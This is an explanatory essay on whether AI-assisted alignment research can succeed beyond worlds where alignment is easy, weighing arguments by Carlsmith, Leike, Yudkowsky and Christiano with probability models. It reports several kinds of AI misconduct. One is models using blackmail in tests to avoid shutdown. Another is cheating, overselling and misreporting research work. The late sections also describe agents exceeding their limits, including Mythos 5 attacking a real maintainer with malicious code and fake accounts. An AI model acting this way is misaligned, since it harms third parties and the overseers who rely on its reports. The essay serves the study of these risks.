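# Whether AI-assisted alignment research works only where alignment is already easy

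## What it means to use AI for alignment research

AI-assisted alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. The leading AI companies think they may be able to build superintelligence within a few years, meaning an AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. None of them knows how to align one, so several plan to have AI systems do much of the research.

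The standing objection to this plan is that an AI able to do good alignment research would have to be creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, and that nobody could safely trust such an AI without first aligning it. If people can align it, alignment was probably easy and they would have solved it anyway. Otherwise, they have no AI researcher to rely on.

In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2023) asked Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, what problems would remain for an automated researcher to solve once somebody had aligned it. Leike said this was an empirical question, since it is hard to predict the order in which AI systems will acquire their skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds the harsher view that AI becomes too dangerous to trust before it becomes useful.

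### Why people alone may not be enough

Present alignment methods rely heavily on human judgement. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Leike told Filan that this method will not scale to much more capable systems, because it assumes that the raters understand what the system is doing in detail. Raters can spot a rude reply, but if they cannot follow a long and complicated program, they can only reward it for looking right.

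Training also cannot cover every situation, so a model has to apply what it learned to circumstances unlike those it trained on. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls such generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He gives the example of a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents observed one limit, against manipulating people to get access, but took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of their training in other settings.

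Despite such incidents, alignment work has often succeeded. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that several models from early 2025 cheated on coding tests, lied, or, in test scenarios, used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Fairly simple additions to the training data then reduced one class of this misbehaviour to essentially zero in Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 on. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a document for Anthropic staff, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. But Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, two other safety researchers, agree with him in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, and Greenblatt expects a lot to break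 down once models far exceed human ability.

The unsolved part may take a great deal of work, and there may be little time for it. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce more capable systems, which then do the research faster. If safety work meanwhile depends on people, who are few and slow by comparison, it will probably come too late unless the job is small. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last revised in October 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI.

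Another, simpler reason to use AI is that experienced alignment researchers are scarce, whereas a company can add AI agents that do research by buying more computer chips. Leike also argued to Filan that if automation helps capability research and alignment research equally, alignment gains more because it starts with a much smaller workforce. That holds only if developers put the agents to work on alignment.

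### From writing code to choosing directions

"AI-assisted" covers a wide range of work. In the 2023 interview, Leike distinguishes ordinary machine-learning engineering (writing the code for an experiment, running it, and looking at the results) from questions peculiar to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight or what to do next once a paper is finished. He expected the industry to automate the engineering in any case and saw the rest as his team's job. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments, conceptual research on what developers should aim for and how they could measure it, and the direct work of making a particular model more aligned, for instance by producing training data.

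AI systems already do much of the engineering in alignment research. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard training and testing jobs mostly by itself, and do most of the work of reading transcripts for bad behaviour. It also passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures for the company's whole research organisation, not just alignment. By mid-August 2026, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than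 half the time.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can increase research output. Suppose all research tasks take equally long and human hours are the only bottleneck. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output can grow at most tenfold; at 99%, a hundredfold; and at 99.9%, a thousandfold. This is why Leike spoke of automating 99% or 99.9% of the work, and why choosing research directions matters so much even though it takes few hours.

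Carlsmith proposes aiming for one point on this range, an "alignment MVP", which is AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People may still supervise an alignment MVP and check its output. He reserves the term "hand-off" for the further stage at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research.

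### Where the plan came from

MVP stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike applied the term to alignment in 2022. He thought that people might never solve alignment once and for all by themselves and did not need to try. They would only need to align one AI system well enough for it to speed up research on aligning the next.

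A year later, OpenAI adopted this as company policy. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. The first step was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run at very large scale. To align that first system, the team planned to train it with AI-assisted feedback and search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

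OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment, so the system meant to make its successors safe will also make them more capable. OpenAI reports that it has reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days. It hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028, which is after the four-year period in its 2023 announcement ends in mid-2027.

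OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Pachocki wants to use the automated research for alignment and to slow development where confidence in safety is lacking. He believes no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported on these plans and found the same division outside the company. Some people hope AI systems that design their successors will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the process itself.

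Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep up, and that it might one day want Claude to align its own stronger successors. Leike's current goal is more modest than the one he helped write at OpenAI. He now argues that researchers do not have to align superintelligence themselves, but have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

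Google DeepMind makes a weaker commitment to using AI for safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress until there is very little time to react, and say that AI may then have to take on more safety tasks. They do not mainly aim to build an AI that can do safety research, though they think their approach could be specialised to that goal. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still recommends that paper as the best account of the team's overall vision. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong contributor frmsaul (2026) calls AI help with safety research the companies' main alignment strategy, a description that fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind.

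### What the plan relies on

All versions of the plan depend on people being able to recognise good research they did not do. The generation–verification gap is how much easier it is to check work than to produce it. The gap is wide for a bicycle lock with three number dials, because finding a forgotten combination can take a thousand tries and confirming it takes one. Leike believes alignment research also has such a gap, since recognising a good idea in a paper is much easier than having it. Other researchers dispute how far this holds.

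Where the gap is too narrow for unaided people, developers hope to widen it with scalable oversight. These methods use AI help, such as critique or debate, to let people judge work they could not judge alone. Leike gives the example of bugs in computer programs. People are bad at finding them, but when a second AI model points to the faulty line and explains the fault, a programmer can often confirm it quickly.

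Oversight is harder if the AI is working against it. An AI is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues an aim of its own. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could sabotage its research results or hold back its best work. He treats this danger separately from the more ordinary one that an AI with no hidden aim produces research nobody knows how to assess.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a rough sketch of a programme for AI-assisted alignment research. Many copies of one AI agent work with human researchers on alignment methods for the next, more capable agent, and together they estimate how likely that next agent is to be free of scheming. The next agent then does the same for its own successor, with people delegating more of the work each time. Scheming at an early stage could undermine every later stage, and the sequence can only start if the first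 agent is not scheming.

### Easy, middle and hard worlds

Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) puts these views on a scale, with each level matched to a technique that would be sufficient if alignment were that hard. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, divides the scale into three bands.

- **Levels 1 to 3 (easy).** AI systems turn out well by default, or with careful use of feedback from people or from other AI systems.
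- **Levels 4 to 7 (medium).** Good behaviour in training no longer shows that a system is aligned. Developers need scalable oversight, then AI research assistance, then tools for reading a model's internal workings, and finally experiments on contained but dangerous systems.
- **Levels 8 to 10 (hard).** Systems change too abruptly for experiments on weaker ones to help. Developers need deep theory in advance or a replacement for deep learning, or the task is impossible.

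An example from the follow-up shows the difference between the first band and the second. An assistant has learned that people mark down false statements, so it is accurate whenever somebody can check. A user then asks whether a new economic policy, too complicated for human experts to analyse, will raise the deficit. The true answer is yes, but the assistant says no because the user would prefer that answer and nobody can mark it down in time.

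The scale is rough. Martin described it in the comments as an "unscientific" aid, meant mostly for people in governance and strategy, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that he would order several of the levels differently. Using the scale to judge the objection is also circular at Level 5, which is defined as the level at which scalable oversight *with AI research assistance* is sufficient, so placing the world there already assumes that AI assistance works.

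To leave the question open, a definition has to refer to research of human quality without specifying who or what does it. Such a definition can draw on Carlsmith's essay, in which he asks whether people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence using only human labour, only by way of an alignment MVP, or by neither route. Once time is taken into account, this gives three kinds of world.

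In an *easy world*, people would very likely solve alignment in time without AI help. Carlsmith argues that AI help would be available there too, since building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, but it would mainly speed up the work. In a *hard world*, no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough. Carlsmith sees two options there, which are to refrain from building superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, for example by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Automated research could still be of some use in a hard world by producing evidence that the problem is this hard.

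In a *middle world*, people alone would probably fail to solve the alignment problem, but enough additional research of top human quality would solve it. That research might come from a field many times larger, from decades of delay, or from AI. The definition does not guarantee that an AI able to do this research would be safe to use, and the objection is that in middle worlds it usually would not be.

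These worlds do not correspond to Martin's bands. A level 8 problem, which requires theory worked out in advance, would belong to a middle world if several thousand more researcher-years could produce the theory. The classification also depends on the pace of AI development. A problem that the present field could solve in twenty years belongs to an easy world if the field has twenty years, and to a middle world if it has two.

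## How to state the claim as a difference in probability

### Two readings of "easy"

The claim that AI-assisted research works only where alignment is easy is ambiguous about which task has to be easy. It could be making an AI researcher trustworthy, or aligning a superintelligence when people do all the research.

If "easy" means easy enough that people can make an AI researcher trustworthy, the claim is nearly true by definition, because the plan needs such a researcher. There may be an exception, since Carlsmith considers getting useful research even from scheming AIs, by using them only for work that people can check very thoroughly and by closing off their other opportunities to do harm. He thinks this idea should scare people, and that developers who try it should move as soon as possible to AIs they know are not scheming. Even where the claim holds on this reading, it doesn't show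 how much AI help adds.

If "easy" means easy enough for people to solve alone, the claim is substantive. It implies that wherever AI help leads to success, people would have succeeded without it, so AI help doesn't raise the probability of success in worlds where alignment is moderately difficult.

The objection is persuasive partly because it moves from one reading to the other. It starts with a true premise, that people have to align the AI researcher, and ends with the conclusion that they would have aligned a superintelligence without its help. That conclusion follows only if people who can align an AI researcher can almost always align a superintelligence too.

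### Carlsmith's comparison of two paths

Carlsmith argues against that assumption by comparing two ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the core alignment research. On the alignment MVP path, they first build an alignment MVP and then use it to help with the rest.

1. An aligned superintelligence could do everything an alignment MVP has to do, and some weaker systems probably could too. Assuming that weaker systems are no harder to align, building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
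2. So if people alone could build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an MVP.
3. The MVP would do alignment research better or more efficiently than people, so they could then finish the job with its help. The MVP path is therefore open wherever the humans-only path is.
4. The reverse need not hold. People might be able to build an MVP but not an aligned superintelligence. The MVP, together with people and with the more advanced AIs it helped to build, might then get the rest of the way.

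AI help turns failure into success only in the cases that step 4 describes. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the step makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than top human researchers. An MVP that was only more efficient would just speed up the work. But in a middle world a speed-up can be enough, because people there run out of time.

The argument shows which paths are open, but not how likely anyone is to succeed on them. A company that could have solved alignment slowly with human researchers might instead build an AI researcher, trust it too much and fail. The four steps therefore don't rule out that AI help could lower the chance of success. Carlsmith does think the MVP path is faster and more likely to succeed for a given amount of time, computing power and human labour, but he bases this on a separate belief that an MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

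### Whether an AI researcher is easier to align

If an AI researcher were only slightly easier to align than a superintelligence, there would be few worlds in which people could align the researcher but not the superintelligence. The LessWrong post *Could we automate AI alignment research* makes this point about the case where the two are equally hard, in which building the researcher first would give people two equally hard alignment problems instead of one.

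The post also gives reasons to expect the researcher to be easier to align. It can be less capable than a superintelligence, since developers can run many copies of it instead of making it smarter. Its goal is narrower than something like maximising human happiness, and its work is easier to evaluate. But alignment research draws on philosophy, mathematics, machine learning and economics, so an AI might need very general abilities to be of much use. The author expected weaker systems to double human productivity at most.

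A discussion below the post describes the difficulty of alignment as a line that rises with an AI's capability, gently in easy worlds and steeply in hard ones. On this view, AI help makes the most difference where alignment is easy for an AI as capable as a good human researcher but hard for a superintelligence. If it is easy for both, people will probably manage without AI help, and if it is hard for both, they will not get a trustworthy AI researcher.

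Anyone who accepts the objection must therefore think that most of the difficulty is already present with an AI as good as the best alignment researchers. Carlsmith acknowledges that this view is possible but doubts it. In his comments on the essay, he lists some of the difficulties that superintelligence would add. It would be more likely to scheme, better at corrupting the evidence from tests, harder to restrict and harder for people to supervise. These are all matters of degree, though, and an AI at the researchers' level might already pose some of the same difficulties.

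Carlsmith also doubts that many people ever expected to take the humans-only path. The classic picture was of a "seed AI" that starts below superintelligence and keeps itself aligned as it improves itself, which is already a form of automated alignment research. He thinks much of the resistance to the plan comes from a narrower worry that building a trustworthy AI researcher will require more alignment progress by people than the plan's supporters expect. Someone with this worry can agree that AI help would be valuable in middle worlds and still expect it to arrive too late.

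### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a different complaint in a comment on the essay. He thought that the MVP's duties changed during the argument. Carlsmith says that people may still have to supervise the MVP, and that AIs could contribute to alignment research by doing limited tasks with short-term targets. But he also says that the MVP does all the intellectual work of alignment research, and his argument depends on it turning large amounts of computing power into research very fast. Byrnes pointed out that this work includes making sure all the pieces come together into a workable plan, which is hardly a limited task. He was "mildly concerned" that the argument unintentionally shifted which alignment work happens before the MVP exists and which happens after.

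The essay *Shell games* compares some alignment proposals to the street trick in which someone moves a ball between cups so fast that onlookers lose track of it. It lists questions that help to catch such proposals, including when an AI is supposed to do its smarter-than-human work, which of its parts do that work, and how much depends on the judgement of its human operators. If the answers keep changing, the proposal may only be moving the hard part around.

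Carlsmith replied that Byrnes could take the MVP to be an AI ready for full hand-off and able to make and pursue coherent long-term plans, but he did not think this would change his analysis much. He also thought people could stay involved without holding up the research if they reviewed the work as it came out and stepped in only when they found a problem.

This settles the definition, but it raises the standard the AI has to meet. An AI that people can hand everything over to is harder to build and to trust than one they supervise, so fewer worlds will have one in time. With a supervised AI, human review limits the speed of research. *Could we automate AI alignment research* gives the example of a paper that takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to read and evaluate. If AI does all the writing and people do all the evaluation, research goes up to 100 times faster. If a proper evaluation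 took 20 hours, it would go only five times faster. Carlsmith's argument can work with either kind of MVP, but he has to mean the same kind when he argues that people can build it and when he argues that it will be enough.

### The formula and an example

To judge the objection, one needs to know how much AI help changes the chance of success. Success here means that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence, either because somebody has worked out how to align one or because developers hold back. The added probability is a sum over the easy, middle and hard worlds:

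*added probability = Σ P(world) × [P(success with AI help in that world) − P(success without AI help in that world)]*

Cotton-Barratt points out in a post on research priorities that valuing extra work on a problem requires comparing what would happen with the work and without it. Here, "without AI help" means that people do the alignment research while AI development continues at its usual pace. AI help would add less if the comparison were with a long pause that gave people decades to work.

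The probabilities of success with AI help should also reflect the plan's possible side effects. Carlsmith mentions worries that developers could use the prospect of AI help as cover for building dangerous systems, that people could become complacent about how much they still have to do themselves, and that efforts to slow AI development could lose attention.

The following numbers are only an illustration, not anybody's estimates.

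| Kind of world | Probability | Success without AI help | Success with AI help | Contribution to added probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.123 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.156 |

AI help raises the chance of success from 0.43 to 0.59, and 0.12 of that 0.16 increase comes from middle worlds. But about two thirds of the successes with AI help (0.39 out of 0.59) still happen in easy worlds. So even if AI-assisted research succeeds mostly where alignment is easy, most of the increase in the chance of success can come from worlds where people alone would probably fail.

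The 0.59 chance of success for AI-assisted research already includes everything people contribute, so combining it with the 0.43 for human research would count people's work twice. Both attempts also tend to fail in the same worlds, the ones where alignment is hard. Treating them as independent attempts, at least one of which has to succeed, would therefore give a chance of success of 1 − (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.59), or 0.77, which is far too high. Even if they were independent within each kind of world, the combined chance would be only 0.63.

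Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such correlations can matter. They imagine ten safety techniques, each of which is enough to ensure safety if it works and has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

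### How the result depends on middle worlds

If the objection is right and AI help adds nothing in middle worlds, the added probability in the example falls from 0.16 to 0.03. Some people hold a similar view, which Carlsmith describes in another 2025 essay, *AI for AI safety*. They think AI labour will be unhelpful, unsafe or both until people have made radical progress on alignment. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also think this progress would require enhanced human researchers.

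AI help can also do harm, so the gain in each kind of world is the share of cases where it turns failure into success minus the share where it turns success into failure. Developers might go ahead with a dangerous system because AI-produced research has given them false confidence. This is a real possibility if, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues, people are less likely to spot errors in such research than in human work. If this cut success in middle worlds from 0.20 to 0.10, it would cancel the gains in the easy and hard worlds, and the added probability would be about zero. The potential loss is even larger in easy worlds, where lowering the success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 would by itself reduce the overall probability of success by 0.04.

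The figure of 0.55 for middle worlds matters most. It will fall back towards 0.20 unless AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. How far the figure can rise above 0.20 depends on whether people can tell good research from bad and on which research tasks AI can take over, because the tasks left to people will set the pace. Experiments with automated alignment researchers provide some evidence on both points. Trust in one generation of AI also has to carry over to the next, or a good AI researcher will not lead to an aligned superintelligence. Misleading safety assessments could push the figure below 0.20.

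The probability of being in a middle world matters too, because somebody might accept everything else and still think that alignment is almost certainly either easy or hopeless. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model that gives one reason to doubt this. In the model, a research problem is solved once total effort reaches a threshold *D*, and effort below *D* achieves nothing. Since nobody knows *D* in advance, extra effort raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly the probability that *D* lies between the old total effort and the new one.

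The model is meant for problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. It treats every doubling of the total effort as equally likely to be the one that brings success, at least within the plausible range. If *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent effort *z* is

*log(z/x) / log(y/x).*

Suppose alignment will take between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely, and people alone can supply 10,000 before superintelligence arrives. Their chance of success is then 25%. If AI help raises the total to 100,000, the chance becomes 50%. The difference is the probability that alignment takes between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, and every world in that range is a middle world.

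Under this much uncertainty, it would be odd to give middle worlds almost no probability. But the model assumes that the problem is solvable. If there is only a 60% chance that any amount of such research would be enough, the gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to 15. The model also counts a year of AI research as equal to a year of human research, which the objection disputes. So it supports the probability of 0.35 for middle worlds much better than the success rate of 0.55.

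### Evidence of danger in hard worlds

Even in a hard world, AI help can raise the chance of success if it leads people not to build a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that automated research could do this by producing evidence that the world is a hard one, even if the AI involved falls well short of an alignment MVP. AI systems could design and run tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, or create deliberately misaligned models for researchers to study. They could also help assess developers' arguments that their systems are safe.

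Suppose thousands of experiments showed that every known way of training a model not to deceive people only taught it to hide its deception better. That would be a strong reason to stop. People could run such experiments themselves, but perhaps not enough of them in time.

The evidence only helps if somebody can act on it. In the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes", or creating the option to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. A company with a lead over its competitors can slow down alone, but only while that lead lasts. A company that drops out of the race leaves the others to continue. National regulation could slow all the companies in one country but not those abroad, so Carlsmith considers agreement between countries the hardest part.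 Advanced AI needs many computer chips from a very specific supply chain, which is one source of leverage.

Carlsmith gives a simple example of how beliefs about the danger could affect a race between two countries. One country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too, since it would rather win and the risk is lower if it does. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which can easily outweigh the benefits of winning. If both countries see the situation this way, holding back can be stable, because neither wants to rush as long as the other does not.

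But a country that does not believe in the danger may rush no matter what its rival does. The evidence therefore has to convince both countries, and a rival may find it harder to accept evidence that AI systems helped produce.

In the numerical example, hard worlds contribute only 0.005 to the added probability, because AI help raises the chance of success there from 0.01 to 0.03. If evidence of danger led to a lasting halt often enough to raise that chance to 0.20, hard worlds would contribute almost 0.05, more than easy worlds do.

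## Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes unsafe to trust

### Two thresholds

In the numerical example, AI help raises the chance of success in middle worlds from 0.20 to 0.55. This requires a period in which AI can speed up alignment research and people can still trust it. Whether such a period exists depends on two levels of capability. The *usefulness threshold* is the level at which AI speeds up alignment research substantially. The *trust threshold* is the level beyond which the methods people have are no longer enough for them to trust AI, either because it might do serious harm or because its research might be wrong in ways they would miss. AI can help only while its capability is above the usefulness threshold and below the trust threshold, which never happens if the trust threshold is the lower one.

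The length of this interval also depends on how fast AI improves:

*length of interval = (trust threshold − usefulness threshold) / rate of progress*

If AI capability rises by one point a month, and AI becomes useful six points before it becomes unsafe to trust, researchers have six months between the two thresholds. If AI begins to speed up its own development and gains two points a month, they have only three months.

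When alignment is harder, AI becomes unsafe to trust at a lower level of capability. If alignment is easy, training with human feedback might keep an AI trustworthy well past the level of the best researchers. If alignment is harder, the same training fails on a weaker system, but an AI still needs about as much skill to write the code for an experiment. It may even need more skill to be useful, because a harder problem may call for more original research. The range of capability in which AI is both useful and trustworthy therefore shrinks as alignment gets harder, which is why people suspect that AI can help mainly where alignment is easy.

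The interval can be shorter in middle worlds than in easy ones without disappearing. Suppose the usefulness threshold is at 10 points and the trust threshold is at 30 in a typical easy world, 16 in a typical middle world and 8 in a typical hard one. The interval is then 20 points long in the easy world and 6 in the middle one. The objection succeeds only if the trust threshold is below 10 in nearly all middle worlds. That depends on how well existing methods work on an AI researcher, whereas a world counts as a middle one because of how much research it takes to align a superintelligence.

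The level of capability at which AI becomes useful and the level at which it becomes unsafe to trust both depend on the task. An AI can be a great help with programming long before it can choose which experiments are worth running. People can also accept code that passes thorough tests from a model they would never rely on to judge whether its successor is safe. AI may therefore become useful before it becomes unsafe to trust for some kinds of work but not for others.

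AI is already useful for engineering. A footnote to *Alignment is not solved* describes an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, they valued the tools as much as an 11 to 33% increase in output. That is far below the tenfold or hundredfold increase that the plan's supporters hope for, though agents have taken over much more of the work since then.

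### Yudkowsky's case that the order is wrong

Yudkowsky expects AI to become unsafe to trust before it becomes useful. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone, says there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. To be useful in his sense, an AI has to carry out a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to prevent everybody else from building a misaligned AI. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act, because if it could, people could probably do the same now without it.

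Yudkowsky also expects methods that work on weak systems to fail on strong ones. More capable systems have new options, and some problems will appear only when an AI has a real chance of overpowering its creators. One such problem is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive the people testing it. Without other information, he guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after this one. If capability then rises quickly, many of those later problems could appear at about the same time.

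A pivotal act is a much higher standard than the usefulness threshold. An AI that runs experiments ten times as fast as people can bring a solution closer without stopping anybody from building anything. Yudkowsky addressed research more directly in a 2023 question session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. When a host asked whether people could get a very intelligent AI to tell them how to fix alignment, he said that if a superintelligence wanted to give the right answer, somebody must already have solved alignment.

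He added that alignment research is one of the hardest tasks to align an AI to do. The AI would have to understand computers, people, and how intelligent adversaries might exploit both. If he had to use AI at all, he would rather have it work on nanotechnology, where the reasoning is more straightforward, and use the results to prevent the next AI from destroying the world. People could also check that work more easily. He said that listeners could use logic to scrutinize a claim about the tensile strength of sapphire, but could hardly tell whether he himself was telling the truth about alignment.

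The remark about superintelligence does not settle whether a weaker AI could help with alignment research, because a weaker AI may be much easier to align. Yudkowsky's point about the nature of the task is harder to answer. It implies that an AI must be unusually capable to be useful for alignment, and that it becomes unsafe to trust at an unusually low level of capability, because it needs broad knowledge of human weaknesses and its work is difficult to check. This applies much more to an AI asked for a complete solution than to one asked to run a given experiment.

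### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, took the opposite view in a 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal. He said that a significant part of his optimism came from the prospect of weak AI systems helping with alignment. He thought the plan could fail in many ways, but that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

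Christiano thought Yudkowsky had never really explained why an AI smart enough to help would inevitably be trying to kill people. He suspected that Yudkowsky believed this because he expected explosive self-improvement to begin before AI was good at other kinds of research, which Christiano thought was probably wrong. He also pointed to an older argument in which Yudkowsky said that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem and that talking might require the same kind of reasoning as pursuing goals. By 2022, language models understood a great deal but were nowhere near able to kill everyone.

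The disagreement was narrower than it sounds, because Christiano accepted that it may be hard to get an AI to reveal what it is really thinking, and he saw a significant probability that everyone would die because nobody had managed it. He expected self-improvement to become critical around when AI became better than people at advancing AI, and he gave about even odds that this would happen before AI made similar progress on alignment. Another participant was more hopeful, expecting five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from AI systems that were not yet deceptive.

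That more hopeful forecast was the first to look doubtful. According to *Alignment is not solved*, early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people in tests at record rates in 2025, although Anthropic removed most of this behaviour before release.

The strongest form of Yudkowsky's view has held up badly. AI systems now do much of the engineering in alignment research, and they have not tried to kill anyone. He could fairly answer that he was talking about AI able to solve alignment, which nobody has built yet. His expectation that new problems would keep appearing as AI becomes more capable has held up better. In late 2025 simple fixes seemed to be working on Claude models, and by the following summer a stronger Claude model was attacking a real software project. But people noticed that failure, survived it and could study it, and Yudkowsky expects that they won't be able to learn this way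 from the problems that matter most.

Christiano's even odds are hard to score because the two events happened at almost the same time. Writing code and running experiments take up much of the time in both capability and alignment research, so an agent that can speed up one can speed up the other. The speedups could still differ if making AI more capable takes less conceptual work than making it safe.

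### Research that looks better than it is

Evidence from 2026 shows two ways in which AI systems that are already useful can be untrustworthy. The milder one concerns the quality of their work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 handled the long and difficult tasks he gave them. In his experience, the models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on work that a program could not easily check.

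He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and left this out of its report. But when he asks such a model directly whether it has followed all the instructions, it typically replies at once that it hasn't.

Having a second copy of the AI review the work helps only up to a point. Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. The reviewer's scores could also be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

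Greenblatt suspects that training rewards models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders cannot assess well. He does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything. Even so, if an AI does sloppy work on questions that are hard to check, developers need a more capable and therefore more dangerous AI to get the same amount of useful research. Greenblatt expects the damage to be increasingly concentrated in safety research, because companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem in ordinary products and much less reason to fix it in conceptual work.

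His account rests mainly on personal experience, and he says he uses AI in ways that make these failures more common and more visible. He saw about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced on tasks like his, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and where checking might not be much easier than doing the work.

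### Agents that overstep their limits

The more serious failures involve actions that nobody authorised. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

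The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

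After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked even in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

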